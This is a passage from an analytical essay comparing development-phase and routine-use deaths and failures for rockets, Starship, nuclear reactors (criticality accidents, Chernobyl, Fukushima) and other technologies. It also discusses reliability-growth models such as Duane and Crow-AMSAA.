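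Neither outright failure came in the first ten flights, but one of the three failures did if the partial failure counts. SpaceX's earlier rocket, Falcon 1, flew five times between 2006 and 2009, and its first three flights failed, according to *How Many SpaceX Launches Have Been Completed?* (Griessel, 2026). If Falcon 1 counts as part of the same development, three of the company's five outright failures with the two rockets (60 per cent) came in its first ten launches. SpaceX may have learned most of its lessons from failure on Falcon 1.

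### Starship: many losses, few deaths

SpaceX launched its much larger rocket, Starship, 15 times between April 2023 and November 2026. Five of the flights failed, all among the first ten. Based on Cross and Vesely's estimates, an experienced developer's new rocket would be expected to have 0.41 failures in that time, so Starship had about 12 times as many as expected.

SpaceX planned for losses in developing Starship. Griessel describes failure as always an option in the company's approach of building, flying and revising. The first Starship broke up less than four minutes after liftoff, and the second lasted eight minutes. The seventh, eighth and ninth flights, all in 2025, also failed. Flying prototypes to find their faults replaces some of the analysis and ground testing that other companies do before a first launch, so their failures are a poor guide to how many Starship failures to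 expect.

Starship's losses are hard to count even with a complete list of flights. The usual tally treats the third flight as a success, although the ship broke up during re-entry. On the tenth, both stages came down in the sea as planned. The tally also counts the 15th flight, in November 2026, as a success. SpaceX caught a ship returning from space for the first time on that flight, but lost the booster. PBS News' *SpaceX's Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that the booster exploded shortly after liftoff, while Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) describes an offshore splashdown instead of the planned catch.

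The line between development and routine use is also starting to blur. Starship is still in testing, so all of its losses count as development losses. But its 14th flight, in September 2026, put 26 working communications satellites into orbit, and Xinhua reports that the 15th deployed another 26. Like the Shuttle on its early missions, Starship is already in use for its intended purpose while its engineers are still finding faults.

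None of the 15 flights carried a crew, and none killed anyone. The programme's one recorded death happened on the ground at the Texas site in May 2026, when a badly secured beam collapsed and pulled down José Luis Bautista, a 25-year-old contractor who had attached his harness to it. ABC Color's *Fallas de seguridad en SpaceX* (2026) describes critical failures in safety procedures, without which he might have survived. His death gives Starship a development share of 100 per cent, but that figure reflects the risks of construction work more than those of rockets.

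### Seven fatal explosions and crashes

Seven accidents caused most of the deaths on the ground from rocket explosions and crashes. In the table, a rocket on its first flight counts as still in development.

| Date | Rocket and place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | | | |
| October 1960 | R-16 missile, Baikonur, Soviet Union | Explosion on the launch pad | 54 to 300 |
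| February 1996 | Long March 3B, Xichang, China | Crash into a village 22 seconds after liftoff | 6 to 100 |
| August 2003 | VLS-1, Alcântara, Brazil | Explosion during launch preparations | 21 |
| July 2007 | Engine for SpaceShipTwo, Mojave, California | Explosion in a test with nitrous oxide | 3 |
| **Routine use** | | | |
| June 1973 | Kosmos-3M, Plesetsk, Soviet Union | Launch explosion | 9 |
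| March 1980 | Vostok-2M, Plesetsk, Soviet Union | Explosion during fuelling | 48 |
| January 1995 | Long March 2E, Xichang, China | Breakup in flight, with falling debris | at least 6 |

By the lowest counts, 84 of the 147 deaths (57 per cent) occurred during development, as did four of the seven accidents (also 57 per cent).

The death tolls of the 1960 R-16 explosion and the 1996 Long March 3B crash remain uncertain. The R-16 was a prototype long-range missile, and the dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. Estimates of how many others died vary more than fivefold. For the Long March 3B, Chinese officials reported 6 deaths, 57 injuries and 80 destroyed houses, while an American source estimated 100 deaths.

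| Rule | Development | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tolls | 84 | 147 | 57% |
| 100 deaths in 1996 | 178 | 241 | 74% |
| 300 deaths in 1960 | 330 | 393 | 84% |
| Highest tolls for both | 424 | 487 | 87% |
| 100 deaths in 1996, counted as routine use | 78 | 241 | 32% |
| Lowest tolls, with the R-16 left out | 30 | 93 | 32% |

If both accidents with disputed tolls count as development, higher tolls can only raise development's share of the deaths. But the 1996 crash is hard to classify, because it was the Long March 3B's first flight and the rocket was also carrying a paying customer's satellite. If it counts as routine use, the higher toll lowers the share to 32 per cent. Excluding the R-16 because it was a weapon and not a space launcher has the same effect.

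Development probably caused more than half of these deaths, but any exact figure is very uncertain. One accident accounts for more than a third of the total by the lowest estimate of its death toll, and for most of the total by the highest.

Smaller accidents hardly change the result. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died in an engine explosion in Berlin in 1930. In 1964 static electricity ignited the upper stage of a Delta rocket at Cape Canaveral, killing three workers. In 2002 a Soyuz-U exploded 29 seconds after launch and killed a soldier. Adding the smaller accidents that are reasonably easy to classify gives 93 development deaths out of 161, or 58 per cent. Three harder cases account for another 13 deaths, and the share could be anywhere from 53 to 61 per cent depending on how they are classified.

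Another 48 people died in other spaceflight-related accidents, most of them industrial. Eight died when a roof collapsed at Baikonur in 2002, and six died in India in 2004 when an experimental block of solid propellant caught fire. Two technicians suffocated in a nitrogen leak during tests for Europe's Ariane 5 in 1995. Several construction workers fell from launch towers. It makes little sense to sort deaths like these by how mature the rocket was, because that doesn't affect how dangerous it is to fall from a tower.

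### Why failures and deaths divide differently

For airliners, development accounts for a much larger share of fatal accidents than of deaths, because test crews are small. Rockets show the opposite pattern if the first ten flights count as development. Those flights account for roughly a quarter of the failures in a 100-flight programme, while development accounts for more than half of the deaths on the ground. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different sets of rockets, but the reason for the difference is fairly clear. Launch failures usually happen far from people, while the deadliest explosions happened when many people were working around the rocket.

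Four of the seven accidents happened on the launch pad, during preparations or in an engine test, and they caused 126 of the 147 deaths, by the lowest counts. Only the two Chinese rockets are certain to have killed people after liftoff. At most about three of the 390 launch failures between 1957 and 1999, or less than 1 per cent, are known to have killed anyone on the ground.

This also makes it hard to say how much deadlier development was than routine use. With 84 deaths in development and 63 in use, the formula from the airliner and Osprey examples gives R = 1.33X. If, for illustration, one launch in ten belonged to development, X would be 9 and development would have been 12 times as deadly per launch. But launches are a poor measure of exposure for people who die before the launch. Hours worked near a fuelled rocket would be a better measure, and nobody has published those figures.

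A rocket's flight record may do little to protect the people fuelling it. The Vostok-2M was already in service in 1980, when lead solder in a fuel filter reacted with hydrogen peroxide at Plesetsk and started a fire. The fire killed 44 people at once, and four more died in hospital.

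## Nuclear power: prototypes, laboratories and commercial plants

Radiation can kill within weeks, but it can also cause cancers decades later that doctors cannot tell apart from other cancers. Estimates of how many people nuclear power has killed in routine use therefore range from a few dozen to many thousands. By any estimate, few people died during development. They account for about 18 per cent of the early deaths, but less than 0.1 per cent of all deaths if the larger cancer projections are right.

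### Deaths in laboratories and prototypes

Most known radiation deaths in development came from criticality accidents, which are unintended nuclear chain reactions. When a uranium or plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If enough material sits close together in the right shape, the reaction sustains itself. Reactors are designed to sustain this reaction, but on a workbench or in a tank it can give someone nearby a fatal dose of radiation in less than a second.

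*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 criticality accidents, 22 at plants that processed nuclear material and 38 in experiments and research reactors. These accidents killed 21 people. The review excludes large power reactors. The table sorts the fatal accidents by whether the work was for reactors or for weapons, because only the reactor work belongs to nuclear power.

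| Date | Place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactor work** | | | |
| October 1958 | Vinca, Yugoslavia | Reactor ran out of control while its detectors were stuck at their maximum | 1 |
| January 1961 | SL-1, Idaho | Control rod pulled out by hand | 3 |
| May 1971 | Kurchatov Institute, Moscow | Fuel rods fanned out as water drained from a tank | 2 |
| September 1983 | Buenos Aires, Argentina | Fuel rearranged without draining the tank | 1 |
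| **Making reactor fuel** | | | |
| July 1964 | Wood River Junction, Rhode Island | Concentrated uranium solution mistaken for a weak one | 1 |
| September 1999 | Tokaimura, Japan | Uranium solution poured into the wrong tank | 2 |
| **Weapons work** | | | |
| August 1945 | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Brick dropped onto a plutonium core | 1 |
| May 1946 | Los Alamos | Metal shell closed over the same core | 1 |
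| April 1957 | Mayak, Soviet Union | Unnoticed build-up of uranium in a vessel | 1 |
| January 1958 | Mayak | Tank of uranium solution lifted by hand | 3 |
| December 1958 | Los Alamos | Stirrer switched on in a tank containing too much plutonium | 1 |
| April 1968 | Chelyabinsk-70, Soviet Union | Uranium shell lowered onto a core | 2 |
| December 1968 | Mayak | Supervisor returned to a vessel after a first burst | 1 |
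| June 1997 | Sarov, Russia | Copper shell dropped onto a core | 1 |

The seven deaths in reactor work are the best count of deaths from nuclear accidents during development. Three of them occurred at SL-1, a small experimental power reactor that the US Army operated in Idaho. On 3 January 1961 its crew was reassembling the control rod drives after a shutdown when someone, for unknown reasons, apparently pulled the central rod out as fast as he could. The power surge caused a steam explosion that killed all three men and lifted the reactor vessel about nine feet (3 metres). The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy called it the first fatal power reactor accident in the United States. It is the only known fatal reactor accident there, according to the description of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report*.

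Engineers at the same Idaho test station had already produced such a surge in 1954, when they deliberately destroyed a small reactor, BORAX-I, by ejecting its control rod. They expected the surge to release 80 megajoules, but it released 135, close to the roughly 133 released at SL-1. No one was near BORAX-I, so the test caused no injuries, whereas the SL-1 crew was working on top of the reactor.

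Most of the harmless experiments also differed from the fatal ones in how far people were from the material. Hugh Paxton, who worked at Los Alamos, recalls in the review's foreword that operators there later ran their experiments from a quarter of a mile away. One of them shouted "a disaster!" during the first accidental burst, but neither that burst nor the later ones hurt anyone. In most of the fatal experiments, people were standing beside the material or moving it by hand.

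The 11 deaths in weapons work are best left out, because governments would have built bombs even if no one had built power stations. Some deaths are harder to classify. The two experimenters who died at Chelyabinsk-70 worked at a weapons laboratory but were studying a type of reactor. Including them would raise the development count from seven to nine. A very strict count would include only the three deaths at SL-1, because the other reactors in the table were not built to generate power.

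The three deaths in fuel-making count as routine use here because the workers were supplying fuel, not testing anything. At Tokaimura, the company's own procedure used steel buckets instead of the approved dissolving vessel, which saved about an hour. The workers then poured the solution into a wide tank instead of the narrow columns that would have kept it safe. Under the plant's licence, a criticality accident was considered not credible. The two Tokaimura deaths are slightly harder to classify because the fuel was for an experimental reactor, but the workers were still manufacturing it to fill an order.

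Criticality accidents at processing plants became more frequent before they declined. McLaughlin and colleagues found none in roughly the first decade of large-scale work, then about one a year in both the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. After the mid-1960s the frequency fell by a factor of about ten. They suggest that production grew faster than attention to safety, until plants hired specialists and replaced wide tanks with narrow ones, in which a chain reaction is much harder to start. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), the most recent reported criticality accident anywhere was still the one at Tokaimura.

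These counts omit accidents on nuclear submarines, some of which killed Soviet sailors, and ordinary industrial deaths in both phases. In 2004, for example, a burst steam pipe fatally scalded five workers at Japan's Mihama power station.

### How many people did Chernobyl kill?

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The accident killed 30 operators and firemen within three months, according to *Chernobyl Accident 1986* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Gale (2026), one of the doctors who treated the victims, reports in *Chernobyl at 40 years* that 29 of the more than 200 people who received high doses died, and that the explosion killed 3 more people. The difference between 30 and 32 deaths barely affects the share.

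By mid-2005, later deaths that doctors tied to individual patients' exposure had brought the total to just under 50, almost all of them rescue workers, according to WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005). In the same news release, the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected countries, projected that up to 4,000 people could eventually die of radiation from the accident.

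That projection covers about 600,000 of the most heavily exposed people, including clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. Scientists calculated the 4,000 cancers rather than counting them. They estimated the doses and multiplied them by a risk per unit of dose, taken mainly from studies of atomic bomb survivors in Japan. This method assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at low doses, and that a dose spread over years is roughly as harmful, after some adjustment, as one received all at once.

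Projections for larger populations give larger totals. In 2006 a team led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis used a similar method to project about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. The team included hundreds of millions of people who had received very small doses. If such doses are harmless, most of the additional deaths will not occur.

Cancer registries cannot easily settle the matter. *Cancers after Chornobyl* describes a group of 360,700 people in contaminated parts of Ukraine whose average external dose was 22.4 millisieverts. With a commonly used risk of about 5 per cent per sievert, the expected number of additional cancer deaths is

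360,700 × 0.0224 × 0.05 ≈ 400

over their whole lives. Ukraine's cancer registry had recorded 26,979 cancers in the group, so an effect of this size would be a change of about 1.5 per cent. The researchers found no overall excess of solid cancers, but a small error in the expected number could hide 400 deaths.

They did find 450 thyroid cancers where they expected about 348. An increase in thyroid cancer is easier to detect in such studies because the disease is rare and the thyroid absorbs radioactive iodine. Most patients survive it. *Cancer incidence in northern Sweden* notes that a WHO expert group similarly found a large increase in thyroid cancer in the former Soviet Union and no other clearly demonstrated increase.

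The absence of an observed excess is therefore compatible with 4,000 deaths or with far fewer. Leaving out the projected deaths means assuming there will be none, which seems less reasonable than using an uncertain estimate. The Forum's figure is a better guide than the European one because it depends less on the effects of very small doses.

### Fukushima's radiation and its evacuation

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three reactors melted down. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted for compensation purposes that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer, but that decision does not prove the cause. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University projected in 2012 that the radiation would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15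 to 1,100.

The evacuation killed far more people. Fukushima Prefecture has certified more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster but not directly caused by the earthquake or tsunami. Many of the dead were old or ill people who had to leave hospitals and care homes or who lost their usual care. Some had lost their homes to the earthquake or tsunami and would have had to move anyway, so the number of deaths due to the nuclear accident is somewhat lower.

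These evacuation deaths should be counted among the deaths caused by nuclear power, because people would not have fled if the reactors had not failed. But including them makes the comparison with Chernobyl uneven, because there is no similar count of deaths from that evacuation. Soviet authorities ordered 164,700 people to evacuate, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*.

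The other well-known commercial accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, melted about half of a reactor's core but caused no known deaths.

### From 18 per cent to almost nothing

The table compares the seven deaths in reactor development with different counts of deaths in use. Every row also includes the three fuel-making deaths. The row for deaths attributed by 2005 uses a figure of 50 deaths for Chernobyl, and the totals above 1,000 are rounded.

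| Deaths counted | Development | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths only | 7 | 40 | 18% |
| Chernobyl deaths attributed by 2005 | 7 | 60 | 12% |
| Early deaths and Fukushima's evacuation | 7 | 2,340 | 0.3% |
| The Forum's projection for Chernobyl | 7 | 4,010 | 0.2% |
| The Forum's projection and Fukushima's evacuation | 7 | 6,310 | 0.1% |
| The European projection for Chernobyl | 7 | 16,010 | 0.04% |

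If only early deaths count, development's share of the deaths also depends on which experiments qualify as reactor development. The share is 8 per cent with SL-1 alone and 21 per cent with the Chelyabinsk-70 deaths added. Including all 21 criticality deaths, even those in weapons work, would raise it to 41 per cent. If projected cancers also count, the share does not rise much above half a per cent in any of these cases.

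The share includes projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl but not from the experiments, in which few people received large doses. The five survivors at Vinca and the two at the Kurchatov Institute in May 1971 received about 33 sieverts between them. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that would add one or two deaths. High doses may be about twice as dangerous per sievert as low ones, but even three or four more deaths would leave the share at about 0.3 per cent under the Forum's projection.

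### A safety test on a working reactor

Chernobyl counts as routine use in all of these shares. The reactor had supplied electricity to the grid for more than two years, but it exploded during a test.

A reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water even after it shuts down. If Chernobyl lost its outside power, its diesel generators would take about a minute to supply enough. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam supply stopped, could run the pumps during that minute. They had tried this three times since 1982 without success, and planned to try again as reactor 4 shut down for maintenance.

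The plan was to run the reactor at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. Its power fell almost to zero during the preparations, and the operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, even after withdrawing most of the control rods. This type of reactor was unstable at low power. The operators had also switched off the emergency cooling system for the test. When they pressed the shutdown button, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly increased the reaction before the rest of each rod could slow it. The World Nuclear Association blames a flawed design combined with serious mistakes by the operators.

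If deaths are classified by purpose, Chernobyl can count as development, which reverses the result.

| Deaths counted, with Chernobyl as development | Development | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths only | 37 | 40 | 93% |
| The Forum's projection | 4,007 | 4,010 | 99.9% |
| The Forum's projection and Fukushima's evacuation | 4,007 | 6,310 | 64% |

There is a reasonable case for this, because the engineers were trying to prove that a safety feature worked, one that a plant should ideally have before it starts operating. The test also put the reactor into a condition that the operators would otherwise have avoided, and the reactor would probably not have exploded without it.

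But Chernobyl is still better classified as routine use. The engineers were testing an electrical backup, not trying to learn how the reactor behaved at low power or what its control rods did. Commercial plants test their safety equipment throughout their operation, just as airlines make check flights after maintenance. If every such test counted as development, a plant could never fully enter routine use. The accident was also deadlier partly because the reactor was a full-sized commercial one, loaded with used fuel and close to a town. Anyone using Chernobyl to forecast where a new technology will cause harm should probably take into account both that the reactor was in service and that people were running a test on it.

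### Core melts per reactor-year

Because deaths are hard to count, core melts are a useful second measure. Benjamin and colleagues count three commercial accidents in which a core melted (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000. Two of the three came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment that they call the first modern, full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, had predicted one per 20,000. They conclude that the real risk at the time of that study was 4 to 10 times the predicted risk.

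A little over 400 reactors have since operated worldwide in most years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which brings the total to roughly 21,000 reactor-years by late 2026. Commercial plants have had no further core melts, so the average rate is now about one core melt per 7,000 reactor-years.

Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one per 34,000 reactor-years to one per 2,400, so it includes the prediction of one per 20,000. If that prediction were right, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 9 per cent. The study examined American reactors, which had a very different design from Chernobyl's.

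The evidence that commercial reactors became safer is similarly suggestive but weak. Two accidents occurred in the first 4,000 reactor-years and one in the next 17,000. If the risk had never changed, there would have been about a 10 per cent chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the early period. The 4,000-year cut-off also falls soon after Chernobyl, so the early rate may look higher than it would with a cut-off chosen in advance. The reactors' ages at the time of the accidents also varied widely. Three Mile Island's damaged reactor had been in commercial service for three months, while the oldest of the Fukushima reactors that melted was about 40 years old.

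Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the gap between prediction and experience to what the study left out. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments kept the operators from understanding what was happening, a possibility left out of the study's estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk assessments did not then cover. In their view, only Fukushima came from a known risk. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's prediction.

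That classification is generous to the prediction. In 2008 the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant's defences could withstand, but the company did not raise them before 2011. The danger was known in that engineers had documented it, as they had with the Shuttle's seals and foam, but the company had not treated it as urgent. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call the danger underappreciated, and reply that a single accident could also be a very rare chance event. Both explanations could be partly true.

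(The count of three treats Fukushima as one accident. Counting its three melted cores separately gives five in 21,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,200.)

The rate for experimental and prototype reactors is less certain because there is no reliable total of the years they ran, but it was almost certainly higher. Accidents badly damaged the cores of at least three in the twenty years after the first reactor started in December 1942: NRX in Canada in 1952, EBR-I in Idaho in 1955 and SL-1 in 1961. Even at the early commercial rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years, three such accidents would correspond to 6,000 reactor-years of experimental operation, or an average of 300 reactors running throughout those twenty years. The real average was much lower, because most of the reactors built in that period started near its end.

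The accidents at NRX and EBR-I killed no one. At NRX, a series of operator errors and faulty safety circuits let the power climb until cooling water boiled in some channels. Because the water had been absorbing neutrons, losing it raised the power further. The accident wrecked the core and flooded the basement with a million gallons of contaminated water, but workers apparently received only low doses, and the reactor was running again in little more than a year.

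By this measure, three of six serious core accidents, or 50 per cent, occurred during development, compared with 18 per cent of the early deaths. Both lists are incomplete. Fuel also partly melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, a prototype near Detroit, and in 1980 at a commercial plant at Saint-Laurent in France. Including these two accidents leaves the share at 50 per cent, but a thorough search would probably find more in both groups.

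## Why the shares differ so much

The share of a technology's deaths that occurred during development ranges from 0% to 100%, mostly because some technologies were used much more than others after approval. For technologies with few accidents, the share also depends heavily on how many people were nearby, on a single very deadly event, or on when development is considered to have ended.

The table gathers the figures from the earlier sections, using the lowest death tolls given for rockets. Its first row includes the Shuttle and the fatal X-15 flight, which also have their own rows.

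| Technology | Deaths in development | Deaths in use | Share by approval | Share under the most different defensible line | Exposure in development | Exposure in use | Largest single event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spacecraft | 7 | 17 | 29% | 88% (Shuttle as development) | Unknown | Unknown (417 spaceflights in both phases) | 7 (Challenger; also Columbia) |
| Space Shuttle | 0 | 14 | 0% | 100% (never mature) | 8 person-flights | 844 person-flights | 7 (the same two) |
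| X-15 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% (research as its ordinary purpose) | 199 flights | None | 1 |
| XB-70 | 2 | 0 | 100% | Undefined (photo flight left out) | Unknown | None | 2 |
| V-22 Osprey | 30 | 35 | 46% | 11% (development ends at handover) | Unknown | Over 525,000 hours | 19 (Marana) |
| Jet airliners | 22 | 31,716 | 0.07% | 0.9% (maintenance and training flights as development) | Unknown | 998 million departures | 583 (Tenerife) |
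| Rockets, deaths on the ground | 84 | 63 | 57% | 32% (1996 crash as use, at its higher toll) | Unknown | Unknown | 54 (R-16) |
| Nuclear power, early deaths | 7 | 33 | 18% | 93% (Chernobyl as a test) | Unknown | About 21,000 reactor-years | 30 (Chernobyl) |
| Nuclear power, with projected cancers and evacuation | 7 | About 6,300 | 0.1% | 64% (Chernobyl as a test) | Unknown | About 21,000 reactor-years | About 4,000 (Chernobyl) |

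Exposure in development is missing from most rows, so some of the calculations below rely on assumed figures.

### Use after approval

Test deaths make up such a low share of airliner deaths mainly because airlines have flown the aircraft so much. On average, one person has died for every 31,500 departures. At that rate, after about 800,000 departures, the 22 test deaths would have made up 46 per cent of the total, the same share as for the Osprey. Airlines made 33.1 million departures in 2025, according to Boeing, or about 800,000 every nine days.

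Suppose manufacturers have made 100,000 test flights, a figure chosen only for illustration. A test flight would then have been 77 times as likely as an airline flight to end in a fatal accident. Testing would still account for less than 1 per cent of the fatal accidents, because airlines would have made about 10,000 flights for each test flight.

The two supersonic airliners, Concorde and the Tu-144, come closest to a controlled comparison. All 16 of the Tu-144's deaths occurred during development. If it had flown as much as Concorde and killed as many people in service (113), those 16 would be 12 per cent of its total.

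Development accounts for 18 per cent of early nuclear deaths, a share that exposure does not explain, because commercial reactors have run for far longer than experimental ones. Long use lowers that share only if it causes more deaths, and Chernobyl is the only accident at a commercial plant in the count.

### People nearby

The ratio of development deaths to deaths in use equals the ratio of fatal accidents multiplied by the ratio of average deaths per accident. For airliners, that is (5 / 645) × (4.4 / 49), or about 0.0007. Separating the two ratios shows how much of each share depends on the number of people killed per accident.

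| Technology | Fatal accidents, development / use | Deaths per accident, development / use | Development share of accidents | Development share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spacecraft | 5 / 3 | 1.4 / 5.7 | 63% | 29% |
| V-22 Osprey | 3 / 10 | 10 / 3.5 | 23% | 46% |
| Jet airliners | 5 / 645 | 4.4 / 49 | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Rockets, deaths on the ground | 4 / 3 | 21 / 21 | 57% | 57% |
| Nuclear power, early deaths | 4 / 3 | 1.8 / 11 | 57% | 18% |

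Small test crews lower the share of deaths that occur during development for spacecraft, airliners and reactors. The Osprey is the exception because its crash at Marana also killed passengers. Its average in use is based on the official count of 35 deaths. For rockets, the averages happen to be equal when the lowest death tolls are used, so the number of people nearby doesn't affect the share.

If every accident had killed the same number of people, airliners would still have by far the lowest share of deaths in development. The other four shares would range from 23 to 63 per cent, and some of that variation may be due to chance. If the Osprey and crewed spacecraft had the same underlying share of accidents in development, a gap at least as unlikely as this one would occur by chance about one time in six.

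### One large event

Removing the largest event from each total is a simple test of how much the share depends on it.

| Technology | Event removed | Its part of all deaths | Development share before | Development share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spacecraft | Challenger or Columbia | 29% | 29% | 41% |
| V-22 Osprey | Marana | 29% | 46% | 24% |
| Jet airliners | Tenerife | 2% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
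| Rockets, deaths on the ground | R-16 | 37% | 57% | 32% |
| Nuclear power, early deaths | Chernobyl | 75% | 18% | 70% |
| Nuclear power, with projected cancers and evacuation | Chernobyl | 63% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The X-15 and the XB-70 are not in this table because each had only one fatal accident, and removing that accident leaves no deaths from which to calculate a share.

Removing an event that caused a fraction *f* of all deaths changes development's share from S to S / (1 − *f*) if the event happened in routine use, or to (S − *f*) / (1 − *f*) if it happened in development. Removing any one crash barely changes the share for airliners, because even the worst on record, the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on a foggy runway in Tenerife, caused only a small part of all airliner deaths. Krock, in *The Deadliest Plane Crash*, gives its toll as 583.

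Leaving out rare disasters would understate a technology's danger, so the figures in the last column are not better estimates of the true share. The test is useful mostly as a warning about technologies that have not yet had their worst accident. In March 1986, 7 of the 8 early deaths from nuclear power, or 88 per cent, had occurred in development. By the end of that summer, the share was 18 per cent. Development's share of spacecraft deaths fell from 67 per cent at the end of 1985 to 38 per cent a month later, after the loss of Challenger.

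### The standard model of falling failure rates

Engineers usually describe reliability growth with a rule that J. T. Duane of General Electric found in 1962. SaRS's *Reliability Growth Models* describes it as a relationship between failure rate and testing time in programmes that make a continuous effort to fix faults promptly. Duane studied aircraft accessories and other equipment. When he plotted total failures against total test time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. That line corresponds to

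N(t) = λt^β

where N(t) is the expected number of failures by exposure *t*, λ sets the overall level, and β determines how the failure rate changes. If β is 1, the rate stays constant. If β is below 1, failures become rarer, and if it is above 1, they become more frequent.

In 1974 Crow turned this into a statistical model in which failures occur at random, at a rate of λβt^(β−1). Engineers often call it the Crow-AMSAA model because the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised it. The current failure rate is β times the average rate so far. If β is 0.5, for example, a system now fails half as often as it has on average since testing began.

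To find how many failures come early, divide the number expected in the first fraction *x* of the exposure by the number expected in all of it, T:

N(xT) / N(T) = λ(xT)^β / λT^β = x^β

Both λ and T cancel, so development's share of the failures doesn't depend on how dangerous the technology is overall. If development is the first 1 per cent of the exposure, it accounts for 1 per cent of the failures when β is 1, and 10 per cent when β is 0.5.

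| β | Failures in the first 10% of exposure | In the first 1% | In the first 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.66 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.36 | 44% | 19% | 4% |

Duane thought that 0.5 would apply to everything. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a handbook on reliability growth, calls that unrealistic. Its historical growth rates correspond to a β between 0.47 and 0.77, with an average of 0.66, for systems whose use is measured in time or distance. For missiles the range is 0.36 to 0.73. (The curve that Everett and Dezfuli fitted to rockets is a version of the same law, but they used β for the rate of decline. Their 0.45 corresponds to 0.55 here.)

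The airliner record is compatible with these values. If there were 100,000 test flights, development would account for 0.01 per cent of all flights and 0.8 per cent of fatal accidents, which implies a β of 0.53. With 20,000 test flights β would be 0.45, and with 500,000 it would be 0.64. This supports the model only weakly, because a wide range of guesses about the number of test flights gives a plausible β.

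Nuclear power fits the model less well. Three of its six serious core accidents happened in experimental or prototype reactors. Assuming, again only for illustration, that those reactors ran for 1,000 reactor-years, β would have to be about 0.22, well below the handbook's range. This is probably because the model describes one design whose faults engineers gradually remove. Many experimental reactors were not early versions of commercial ones, and their operators used them in riskier ways.

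### How much deadlier the early period can be

Benjamin and colleagues report that early risk was up to 12 times mature risk in Duane's data and up to 6 times in the Army's data, which covered helicopters, missiles, navigation systems and ground radar. They attribute a factor of two in each case to better technology and the rest mostly to the removal of faults that engineers had missed or underestimated. The Department of Defense gives an average of a little over 3 times for the Army's systems.

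These ratios limit how much of the difference reliability growth can explain. If the formula S = R / (R + X) is applied to failures instead of deaths, R is the ratio of the failure rates and X is the ratio of the exposures. Most failures then occur in development only if R is larger than X. Even if R is 12, testing would have to make up more than about 8 per cent of the technology's total exposure for that to happen. With the same R and an X of 10,000, only about 0.1 per cent of the failures occur in development.

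R varies between programmes. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that when a programme uses familiar technology under little time pressure, the risk engineers have missed is about equal to the risk they have calculated. When the technology is new, the pressure extreme and safety a low priority, the missed risk can be up to nine times the calculated risk. The total early risk would then be between 2 and 10 times the calculated risk, a fivefold difference. Exposure after approval varies far more, from no departures for the XB-70 to nearly a billion for airliners.

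### Where the model fails

According to the power law, the failure rate keeps falling for as long as testing continues. In practice there is a limit, because engineers don't fix every fault and their fixes don't always work. The Department of Defense handbook puts the average fix at 70 per cent effective, meaning that it removes 70 per cent of the failures a fault was causing. If engineers try to fix the faults behind 95 per cent of the initial failure rate, the fraction left at the end is

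1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.335

The failure rate can therefore fall to about a third of its starting value, but no further without a redesign or better fixes.

Jones, in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, examined 14 sets of failure data from military handbooks and an engineering journal. In four sets, the failure rate did not improve and ended at two to five times its initial value. In nine of the others, the rate fell quickly and then levelled off, typically at 10 to 20 per cent of its initial value. The rapid decline usually lasted about six failures.

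The exact percentages are uncertain, because Jones generally calculated the initial rate from a single failure. In the largest data set, the first of 56 failures came after 0.7 units of time, and if it had come slightly later, the improvement would have looked much smaller. The percentages also depend on the fitting method. For the same 56 failures, Duane's graphical method gives a β of about 0.72, which would put 3.7 per cent of the failures in the first 1 per cent of exposure. Crow's method gives a β of 0.93, which would put 1.4 per cent there.

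Whether the failure rate levels off matters little for a short programme but a lot for a heavily used technology. Suppose development makes up 0.01 per cent of all exposure. Under the power law with a β of 0.5, 1 per cent of failures occur during development. If the failure rate is instead constant after development, at a tenth of its level during development, the share is 0.1 per cent.

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) criticises the model's smooth curve because a system improves only when someone changes it. Improvement comes in steps, and the larger ones tend to come early because frequent faults show up first. But the risk can also stay flat until an accident reveals a serious fault, or rise after a design change, and both happened on the Shuttle.

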